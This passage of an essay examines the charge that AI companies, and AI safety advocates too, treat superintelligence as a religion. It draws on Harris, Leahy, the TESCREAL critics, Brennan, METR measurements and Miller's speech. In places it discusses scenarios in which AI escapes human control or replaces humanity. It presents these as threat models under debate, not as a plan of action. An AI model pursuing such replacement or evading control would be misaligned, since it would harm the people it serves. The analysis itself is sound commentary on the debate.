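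He then read out a friend's summary of conversations with people at the top of the industry. According to the friend, many of them, when pressed, say that AI is inevitable, that digital life will replace biological life, and that this is good anyway. The friend said they have "some ego religious intuition that they'll somehow be a part of it". Bartlett said the description gave him goosebumps because it matched what he had heard, usually secondhand, about private conversations. Nobody named the friend or the executives. This is much weaker evidence than Hao's interviews, and several company leaders publicly reject the successionism it attributes to them.

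Harris did use the idea in an argument, though. He said nuclear treaties are possible because each side knows the other dreads nuclear war. But a chief executive who thinks superintelligence is inevitable may find even extinction bearable, provided he is the one who "built the digital God that replaced humanity". Fear would not restrain such a person as it restrained the superpowers.

In the same interview Harris also gave a non-religious explanation, that each company cuts corners because it expects to lose to a less scrupulous one if it slows down. A chief executive who feels trapped in this way should welcome an enforceable treaty that also stops his rivals, while one who longs to meet his god should resist it. Harris's remedies suit the first kind of executive better. He wanted the leading powers to agree on red lines, and companies to build narrow AI for schools, farms and factories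 instead of "a super intelligent, uncontrollable God in a box". He also wanted compulsory safety tests and protection for whistleblowers. A treaty could still work if the companies were full of believers, since governments would enforce it, and Harris pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to survive and stay in control.

Harris repeated the case at the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who pioneered the methods behind modern AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* is a recording of the panel. Harris said that people at the companies believe in AGI whether or not anyone else does. He said it was "like a religion" to them, because they thought they were building a god and expected to succeed. He was inconsistent in treating confidence that AGI is achievable as the mark of a religion, because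 he had told Bartlett in November, "I do think that we're going to get there."

Harris also told a broader version of one of his stories at Davos. In November he had described one unnamed co-founder who said he would take a hypothetical gamble with an 80 per cent chance of utopia and a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies. At Davos he said that "the very top lab leaders" believe these are the actual odds and are willing to take the bet. He may have heard more in the meantime, but he didn't say so.

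Bengio described the same gamble in more calculating terms. He had heard that some people in Silicon Valley compare the 30 or so years they have left with a 50 per cent chance of living almost for ever, perhaps by uploading their minds to a computer. They take the gamble because it might give them a thousand years on average, even though the other 50 per cent is the chance that humanity ends. Bengio objected that uploading is "not scientifically realistic" and that people with children would choose differently. Both objections are compatible with expecting superintelligence. The gamblers he describes are selfish rather than devout, and might well stop if someone convinced them that immortality was unattainable.

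The moderator, Kenneth Cukier of The Economist, told Harris that the score in his earlier campaign against social media companies was "zero Tristan, 100 evil empire", and asked why he would do better this time. Harris said he wasn't confident. He thought people lacked "collective clarity" about where AI was heading, and that if all eight billion knew what a handful of builders believed, there would be "a global revolution". Bengio also put his hopes in public opinion, which he thought would push companies and governments to act. If Harris's plan is to expose what the builders believe, it depends heavily on whether he has described their beliefs correctly.

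In April 2026 Harris appeared on Chris Williamson's podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He mentioned a joke inside OpenAI about covering the world in data centres and solar panels, and in his next sentence presented it as something the company wanted. He said the aim was a "super intelligent god entity" that would replace humanity. Williamson replied that he felt he had found out who the bad guy was but had "no idea how he got there". Harris started again with OpenAI's aim of automating all mental work, which was easier to follow.

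He was more convincing when he quoted his friend Daniel Schmachtenberger, who says that people cannot have "the power of gods without the wisdom, love, and prudence of gods". Here Schmachtenberger accepts that the power is real and criticizes only recklessness, without accusing anyone of worship.

### The Compendium and its five groups

Leahy and his co-authors wrote *The Compendium* for readers with no technical background. They argue that "ideologically motivated individuals" began the race to AGI, that large technology companies now pay for it, and that governments will soon join in. On Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), Leahy said the race makes no sense in purely economic terms and has a "very deep ideological, even religious aspect". He sorted the people behind it into five groups:

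- Utopists think that AGI in the right hands, meaning theirs, will bring paradise. Leahy named Amodei, Sutskever and many effective altruists.
- Big technology companies want power.
- Accelerationists think that technology cannot be bad.
- Zealots would welcome AI replacing humanity. He named Page and Richard Sutton, and called the group small.
- Opportunists worked on blockchain before this and want money.

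This is more useful than saying that "they" are building a god, because it shows that the complaint about values fits few people. Leahy considered the utopists the biggest problem, because a good enough utopia excuses any means of reaching it, whereas a ruthless corporation is "more evil, but it's more predictable" and therefore easier to regulate. He made an exception for the case where AGI is near and the corporations know it.

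The first group also includes many of the people whom critics of AI safety call a cult. Leahy included them deliberately, saying he wanted to "drive a wedge" between safety advocates who want to stop AGI and those who want to build it carefully. He said policymakers in Washington hear from the movement that AI could kill everyone, ask whether to ban it, and are baffled when the answer is "no". His accusation is therefore partly a quarrel within the safety movement, and anyone who uses it to defend the whole movement is also accusing half of it.

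Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, explains the race without religion. In Keep the Future Human, he says that companies are "quite honest" about wanting productivity for society and profits for themselves, and that idealistic researchers no longer control the process. Leahy agreed that big technology companies had become the main force, so by 2024 his religious explanation applied better to the race's origins than to its continuation.

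Leahy and his co-authors ask readers to "oppose this ideology", meaning the belief that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. They can reject this belief without doubting superintelligence, because they think the AI would hold the power. The usual argument for racing is that China will build AGI if America doesn't. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the other does. Leahy replied that if nobody can control AGI, a country gains nothing by joining the race and everyone just dies "marginally faster". Harris similarly told Bartlett that people who worry China will build "it" forget that "it" is the same uncontrollable system.

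If Leahy is right about control, the case for racing fails. But if the winner had an even chance of controlling its AGI, a government that dreaded a Chinese victory might still choose to race. The two sides therefore need to argue about how hard control is. Leahy and his co-authors think it will take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize. They may be right, but calling the other side an ideology doesn't show that they are.

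Leahy and Harris both carelessly repeated Musk's side of his quarrel with Page as settled fact. According to Harris, Page said it would be fine "if the digital God took over". Tegmark's account is milder, and Leahy was speaking on the podcast of the institute Tegmark leads.

Their best argument is about consent. Leahy said that whether to build AGI was up to humanity, not him, and that it would be wrong for him to force even his own favourite future on everyone else. Harris protested that "six people" were deciding for eight billion. This objection doesn't depend on the six people's beliefs or sincerity, and it is just as strong if they are right that AGI is near. It also answers the worry that safety advocates might do anything to prevent extinction, provided they accept the same limit. Leahy wanted executives caught in the race to publicly ask governments, newspapers and trade unions for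 help. He and his co-authors also wanted readers to help build global institutions strong enough to stop the race.

### Who heard them

Tegmark's remark spread furthest because newspapers reprint Associated Press stories. The Independent and the National Catholic Reporter both carried it, which shows that editors liked the quotation but isn't evidence that readers changed their minds. The open letter that Tegmark helped to organise in 2023, which asked laboratories to pause, drew 33,000 signatures. Those are better evidence of support, but people signed the letter two years before he talked of prophets.

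Leahy's audience was smaller. His interview had 5,100 plays on one hosting site, according to the Future of Life Institute page there. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Compendium* drew one comment, about a footnote on training costs. On LessWrong, a reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as about 121,000 American households, while *The Compendium* had put the figure at 1,000. Neither reader discussed its account of motives.

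That account did win over at least one religious group. In early 2026 the Buddhism and AI Initiative published *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, a history based partly on *The Compendium*, and announced courses for Buddhist communities. The timeline calls AGI a "hyperstition", an idea that becomes real because people believe in it and then build it. Harris had similarly said that investors and builders create inevitability by believing in it. This argument avoids the campaigners' difficulty, because they can criticise a belief for its effects while granting that it may prove correct. However, even if belief attracts the money to build data centres, it cannot make the technology work.

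Leahy was still talking about the subject in July 2026, after he had moved to the campaign group ControlAI. In *The Ideology Behind AI* (Wright, 2026), he and Wright discussed "the 'cult' in Silicon Valley culture" for about 13 minutes.

The companies seem not to have answered any of this directly. Bartlett said he had been inviting Altman onto his podcast for two years and suspected that Altman or his staff did not want this conversation, but those invitations began long before Harris called anyone's motives religious. It was also easy for the companies to stay silent, because Harris attributed the worst statements to people he did not name and no executive had a quotation to deny.

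## Critics who say both camps share one faith

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, describes a single worldview with Marc Andreessen at one end, Eliezer Yudkowsky at the other, and the Future of Life Institute among the "moderate" positions in between. Torres and Timnit Gebru call this worldview TESCREAL and think it drives the race to AGI. Their criticism therefore extends to the institute co-founded by Tegmark, who mocked AI executives as prophets. If Torres and Gebru are right, the cult charge and the counter-charge are both true, and safety advocates gain nothing by calling the other side a religion.

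### Seven ideologies and their ancestor

Torres coined the acronym in 2023 to avoid repeating seven long words. Gebru and Torres made their full case in an April 2024 paper in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The table follows Torres's account in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Ideology | Main idea | Link that Torres draws |
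|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to remake the human species | Early transhumanists included leading eugenicists |
| Extropianism | Progress and self-transformation should never stop | Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part |
| Singularitarianism | Technology will soon advance faster than people can follow | Larry Page hired Ray Kurzweil, a leading advocate, at Google |
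| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its manifesto and gave AGI its name |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Rationalists turned their methods to ethics |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future is a moral priority | Effective altruists developed it, and longtermists pioneered AI safety |

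Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and lists four things that Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies have in common: shared roots and members, an eschatology (a doctrine about the end of history), discriminatory attitudes, and great influence funded by billionaires.

The seven ideologies have their roots in eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s, a second wave of eugenicists hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism and the other six ideologies in this second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

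This is the weakest part of the case as an argument against anyone now alive. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and people don't think worse of wildlife conservation because of him. Torres has better evidence in a passage by Bostrom, who suggested that civilization might depend on having enough intellectually talented people and worried that such people were having fewer children. Bostrom listed this among the existential risks, meaning events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. So an old eugenic fear survived into modern writing about extinction. But a reader can reject that passage and still accept Bostrom's argument about AI, because neither depends on the other.

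The critics also give different accounts of where effective altruism came from. Torres presents it as the result of rationalists turning to ethics. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, traces it to utilitarian philosophy and to attempts to measure which charities save the most lives.

### Two forecasts about one paradise

Torres puts "doomers" and accelerationists in one movement because both hope for the same future, in which people become immortal, remake themselves and fill the galaxy with trillions of descendants. Both see superintelligent AI as the quickest way there, and they disagree only about how likely it is to kill everyone first. By Jaiswal's account, Gebru and Torres call the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

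Torres calls this a secular religion and says some twentieth-century atheists invented it because they missed the hope that Christianity had offered. It has a heaven, which people will build themselves, and a form of resurrection, which is freezing the dead until someone can revive them. It lacked a god, so its followers set out to make one, a machine that Torres says will be a demon if it turns on them.

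Torres argues that the danger lies in the arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the present world population. Anyone who takes that figure at face value should accept almost any sacrifice of living people in return.

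In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres admits that nobody in the movement was calling for violence or mass surveillance in 2021. Torres worried then about what the movement's ideas could justify, and by 2023 thought Yudkowsky had supplied an example by endorsing military strikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

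That is good evidence about Yudkowsky but poor evidence about Tristan Harris, who wants narrow AI for schools, farms and factories, or about a parent who wants AI stopped so that their children can lead ordinary lives. The claim that both camps hope for the same heaven fits the people who started the argument much better than it fits many who joined later.

Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* reports that Andreessen embraced the label "TESCREAList" and for a while listed it in his Twitter profile beside "cyberpunk activist". He likes to joke, so this proves little, as with Verdon's "meta-religion".

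Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about what the ideas caused. Jaan Tallinn, one of the safety movement's main donors, was also an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That comparison is hard to measure, and chip makers and investors have arguably done as much. But people who feared AGI did help start the companies now building it, and the safety movement cannot blame accelerationists for that part of its history.

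Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres do not say everyone working on AGI holds these views. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres writes that the AGI race emerged from a "movement". This is a stronger term than "bundle", because members of a movement usually know they belong to it.

### Becker's technological salvation

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker makes a similar case without using the acronym. He calls the shared belief the "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell's review quotes his summary: "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest."

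Becker's version of the criticism is easier to apply than Torres's, which rests on intellectual ancestry, because a reader can ask whether a particular person holds the belief Becker describes. Safety researchers hold it if they think alignment is the last serious obstacle to abundance and long life, and some plainly do. Campaigners who would never want AGI built do not hold it. Becker thinks the believers ignore physical limits, and that accepting those limits makes it easier to see people's real political choices.

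His book opens with the hopes of Yudkowsky, the safety movement's founder, for perfect health, immortality and "mansions with robotic servants for everyone", rather than with Altman or Musk. Safety advocates who look to the book for arguments against the labs will therefore find that it also criticizes their own movement.

Farrell compares the believers to the alchemists who won the support of Emperor Rudolf II in Renaissance Prague. He also allows that strange beliefs may be useful. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to save and invest, which helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that the quest for eternal life may similarly have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative. If so, the models may or may not work, even if the belief behind them is a faith.

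### How general readers met the argument

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published a version of this argument for general readers, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025). Heaven called a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". By "conspiracy theory", he meant that belief in AGI resembles conspiracy thinking, although companies announce their work on AGI publicly. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes had already used the same phrase against Torres and Gebru, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

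Within a month, the Genetic Literacy Project had turned Heaven's article against the safety movement. It reposted an extract as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), under a headline that called this fear "just another conspiracy theory". This was partly excusable because Heaven's opening describes believers who feel "privileged (or doomed)" to live through a great change, but his own title was about AGI rather than the fear of it.

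Catholics also criticized both camps together. Schneider (2026) argues in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* that a central purpose of the Pope's encyclical on AI is to counter the "secular apocalypses" that have spread in AI culture.

In August 2026, the Washington Post published the next prominent version, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026). Shullenberger likens Silicon Valley to a "burned-over district", after the part of New York State that went through repeated religious revivals in the early nineteenth century. He compares the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to the feuds of "splinter sects". He argues that people used to treat technology as a means but now pursue superintelligence as an end. As evidence, he cites Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

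This is a fair account of where the idea began, but not of what Yudkowsky thinks now. Shullenberger acknowledges this when he says Yudkowsky turned radically against AI. Shullenberger also objects that Yudkowsky never attended college and has no formal technical training. That is a reason to check Yudkowsky's view against those of highly trained experts, and two of them, Hinton and Bengio, share his fear.

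Nathalie Maréchal's essay on the "cult of AI" followed in September. She writes that until 2025 she thought such ideas too silly to spend time on, but changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power". Some of her colleagues disliked the acronym TESCREAL, so she offers substitutes, including Becker's phrase. She says the believers want a world in which most people are superfluous and a few oligarchs rule.

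Maréchal defines AGI as a class of "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Hardly anyone would expect such beings to exist. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work and requires neither sentience nor omnipotence, so someone who expects AGI in that sense believes much less than Maréchal suggests. She also treats the view that AI is the most transformative technology of all time as an idea that began in the cult and that respectable people now accept as fact. Her main example of the cult's morals is Musk, but one man's behaviour can't support a case about a whole industry.

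Her definition clearly includes safety advocates. When she says believers think machines may matter morally as much as people, she links to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and a paper on Bostrom's website.

### The reply in Asterisk

The fullest reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which the rationalist Ozy Brennan wrote for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan first concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions: human minds are not unique, the future will soon get very strange, AI matters enormously, and intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand their quarrels.

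The comparison also shows that the camps' shared premises settle little of their dispute, since a Democrat's argument against a Republican tax cut does not fail just because both parties believe in voting.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Torres's definition invites this objection because it counts anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies, and a friend, a grant or a conference can link someone to an idea. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the term "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores much of AI's history. Torres replied that polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

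Brennan responds to the religion charge by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world makes a community a religion.

Brennan's answer to the arithmetic starts with "Pascal's mugging", the philosophers' name for a case where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify anything. Most philosophers, including longtermists, treat it as a paradox to solve, not as advice. People who work on AI risk also don't rely on tiny chances, because they think catastrophe is fairly likely and fairly soon. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act even without counting future people.

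This defence works, but Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to get off the "crazy train", the rationalists' phrase for following an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Torres is entitled to find that alarming. Most moral philosophers have the same difficulty, but as Brennan says, rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on their conclusions.

Brennan then turns the accusation back on Torres. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force. Torres has also called for an end to economic growth and perhaps to technological innovation. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. That is a good question about Torres's politics, but Gebru and Torres could be right about the AGI companies even if Torres's ideal society would be a disaster.

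The essay is less clear about what the two sides disagree over. Brennan first calls the disagreement factual, since people who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about the climate. Later Brennan says the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The factual version is better, and people can test some of it.

### Checking the faith against the machines

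METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people took to do the same task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

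METR's figures for particular models are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours could therefore have a true horizon of anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

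Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

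Naam thinks the believers are badly wrong about the pace, but he bases this on comparing two sets of measurements, and even he calls the real abilities impressive. People can argue about AGI this way only because the belief has observable consequences.

Mathematics is a harder test, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and if Riemann was right, its error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula misses by about 130, well under the square root of a million, which is 1,000. Nobody had proved that this limit always holds.

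On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct.

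Alpöge guided the work, so the proof does not show that a machine can do whatever a mathematician does. That limit and METR's results on judgement leave room to deny that AGI has arrived. But Heaven's phrase "unmoored from reality" is hard to defend when a machine has helped settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. The more general machine he had in mind now looks like a further point on a curve that people are measuring. Farrell's position has a similar problem. In June 2025 he wrote that he and most members of a leading AI society doubted that current methods would produce self-improving AGI any time soon. He republished the review in October 2026 in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026), although alchemists never made gold, whereas AI has helped produce a proof.

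The evidence doesn't support the rest of the supposed creed. METR has measured nothing that bears on immortality, uploaded minds or 10⁵⁸ digital people, and it hasn't shown that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That forecast requires capable machines, but safety advocates also need to show that people will fail to control them.

Some advocates do run ahead of the measurements. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They base this largely on one uncertain number, METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which METR says could be anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Unlike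 a sect with a fixed date, however, they moved away from 2027 and then back to it as evidence came in, and they asked readers to point out mistakes. As recently as August, the most confident of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029.

### The complaint about values

Gebru and Torres's practical argument is that a system meant to do everything is unsafe, because engineers cannot design tests for a product with no defined purpose. They want "well-scoped" systems that do particular jobs. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, and AI's progress makes it stronger. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure", roughly what Gebru and Torres warned about.

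Progress also can't settle whose interests count. A longtermist who thinks that losing trillions of unborn people would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive holds a moral view, which no benchmark could refute. Torres finds the view monstrous. Brennan replies that anyone who worries about climate change also cares about people who don't exist yet. Both have a point, because most people care about future generations, but it is unusual to let the interests of 10⁵⁸ future people outweigh those of the eight billion now alive. Few safety advocates need to go that far, and those who reject this weighting could answer much of Torres's complaint by saying so.

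Maréchal's charge that the industry wants to make people superfluous applies more strongly to the companies than to the campaigners, and it doesn't depend on her remarks about cults. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at paid work, and people may reasonably object to that aim however likely it is to succeed.

### Borrowed arguments

Safety advocates who quote these critics against the laboratories risk undermining their own position, because the same arguments apply to it. If expecting a godlike machine is a mark of faith, Yudkowsky and Leahy show it as clearly as Altman does. If an idea is suspect because it came from science fiction and Extropian mailing lists, so is the fear of misaligned AI, which came from the same places. If rich believers discredit a cause, Tallinn and Moskovitz discredit AI safety. Quoting Hao's reporting on OpenAI carries the same risk, since she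 found believers on both sides.

The reposting of Heaven's article shows how easy it is to redirect such an argument. Advocates cannot easily object, because the editors applied his reasoning to people who do share the belief he attacked.

Safety advocates can borrow some of the critics' arguments without risk because those arguments concern conduct. They can join Gebru in asking how anyone will test a system meant to do everything, or Maréchal in asking who will own the machines and who will lose their work. Neither question depends on who founded LessWrong. Advocates can also admit the shared history, since "we helped to start this and now think it was a mistake" is more credible than "they are the real religion".

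Support for halting AI research doesn't depend on believing in transhumanism, longtermism or a future in space. Torres rejects all three and still wants the research to stop, possibly for good.

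## Geoffrey Miller's "false god" speech

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that superintelligence was a "false god" and that its builders had created a "trendy millenarian cult". The conference is an annual meeting of the nationalist and religious American right, and had about 1,200 registered attendees. Tegmark, Harris and Leahy told the general public that AI companies were trying to build a god, and Miller took the same message to a mostly religious audience. He is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who has taught courses on effective altruism and considers himself a rationalist in many ways. He thinks the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity is well over 50 per cent.

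Miller went to the National Conservatism conference to recruit allies. He posted the full text of his speech on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025), explaining that most AI safety campaigners lean left and were neglecting the party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### Five things superintelligence would ruin

Miller told the conference that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction but soon moved on, because many people seemed to him "weirdly unconcerned" about it. For the rest of the speech he assumed that everyone survives, and asked whether conservatives would like the result.

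Miller's best argument was about work. He said a superintelligence would learn any new job faster than a person could retrain for it. This was his reply to economists' usual expectation that new jobs will replace the ones machines take. He then asked how long AI companies would go on supporting everyone else. He put the cost of a universal income at $20 trillion a year and said the companies might pay it for a while, but doubted they would for generations. This is close to the question that the OpenAI researcher Hao interviewed could not answer, and it is a good question whether or not anyone's view of AI is a religion.

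In other passages written for this audience, Miller compared superintelligences to immigrants who will never assimilate and will out-breed the natives, and warned that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values".

In the last part of the speech, Miller turned to religion. He described most American AI developers as atheists who regard traditional religion with "bemused contempt" and have filled the "god-shaped hole in their souls" with faith in a coming superintelligence. He said they speak of summoning a "sand-god" because sand is used to make silicon chips, chips make superintelligence possible, and superintelligence means "omniscience, omnipotence, and omnipresence". He said such a god would offer no real love or mercy, but might forbid people to have any other god.

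This is weak evidence about what developers believe, because Miller quoted none of them. Balwit says that "building God" is a running joke among AI researchers, and "sand-god" sounds like another. The contempt is not universal either. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport retells a story about a non-Catholic technology leader who attended an optional Mass during a Vatican meeting on AI. He said he was building something that would change life and wanted to "keep in touch with what humans have always cared about". Newport found this chilling, but it doesn't sound like contempt.

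Miller also said the cult had "millions" of members, whom he listed as "tech bros, AI devs, VCs, Rationalists, and effective accelerationists". Andreessen had called safety advocates millenarian in 2023. Miller applied the same word both to venture capitalists like Andreessen and to many of the people Andreessen had attacked.

### The call to stigmatise

Miller wanted governments to use regulation and treaties to shut down all development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) worldwide. He also called for a global campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" and to treat such people as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

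Nguyen reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, published in The Verge, that Miller was calling for "a literal holy war". The words "holy war" do not appear in Miller's text, and he says he wants ostracism and opposes violence. He argued in an earlier essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, that violence for a social cause nearly always backfires because activists lose their moral advantage. But he is partly to blame for the misreading, because he told the conference to shut the industry down "with extreme prejudice", a phrase known as a euphemism for assassination.

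Later that day he tried the accusation on someone from the industry. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and government agencies, and he had just told the conference that technology founders were as heroic as America's Founding Fathers. By Nguyen's account, Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry consisted largely of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who want mass unemployment and see humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had used the same image in 2014, but for something he hoped was untrue.)

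Sankar agreed with Miller that Silicon Valley treats AGI as a religion. He said its secular culture had "filled the God-shaped hole in their heart with this belief towards AGI". He denied only that this implied "a transhumanist future", and described AI as a tool for enterprising Americans. Agreeing did not weaken his position, because he was presenting himself as a toolmaker and the accusation applies only to worshippers. Any AI company can respond this way. He could not have agreed so easily with Miller's arguments about extinction and jobs, because they concern what the machines will do, regardless of how their makers feel about them.

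### Irrationality and idolatry

Miller spoke at a conference where priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings, and most of his listeners had a faith and were proud of it. Among secular people, calling a belief religious suggests that the believer has stopped looking at the evidence. That insult made little sense for this audience, but they could object to faith in the wrong thing, which the Bible calls idolatry.

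The Catholic Church had already made this charge with more care. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns that people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning. It says that "substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry", and that AI may be more seductive than older idols. The Catholic website Missio Dei considers the note's most important lesson to be its next point, that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself". On this view, the idolater is really admiring human power, and ends up enslaved to something people made.

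Accusations of irrationality and idolatry call for different evidence. An AI company accused of irrationality can point to what its models do, as Anthropic can with Claude's part in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such results don't answer a charge of idolatry. Biblical writers often mock idols for being unable to see or speak, but they also describe false gods as demons, and Miller ended his speech by calling superintelligences "the most dangerous demons the world has ever seen". People who believe in demons consider them real and powerful, so Miller could expect godlike AI as firmly as Altman does and still call it a false god. But if secular campaigners share that expectation and treat it as the mark of a religion, their accusation also applies to them.

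For the same reason, the accused have trouble clearing themselves. To find out whether someone worships a machine, an outsider has to ask what that person trusts it with and would sacrifice for it. Levandowski's church is a fair example of worship. But Miller's list of cultists must include many engineers who rely on AI as a tool, hoping it will find a cancer drug, and many rationalists who expect it to kill everyone rather than save them.

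His word "apostates" fits even less well. An apostate has abandoned a faith, but Miller had described most developers as atheists, and many of them presumably never had one. Miller isn't a believer either. A reader of the published speech asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and suggested that it would be manipulative to talk as if he shared his listeners' fears when he didn't. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for several decades and now called himself an agnostic, because the universe might be a simulation and its programmers would be no different from gods "from our point of view". By that standard, a sufficiently powerful AI might count as a god too. His listeners can call it a false god because they think a god must be more than powerful, but Miller doesn't seem to have that reason.

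He told the same reader that he had no objection to modest human genetic selection or modification. According to Nguyen, many social conservatives consider genetic modification an insult to Christian laws of nature. All this is a reason to read the religious passages more warily than the rest, as Aikin allows when speakers don't mean what they say. It doesn't make Miller's fear of extinction insincere, and he clearly said that he opposed replacing humanity with machines.

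### Pope Leo's Tower of Babel

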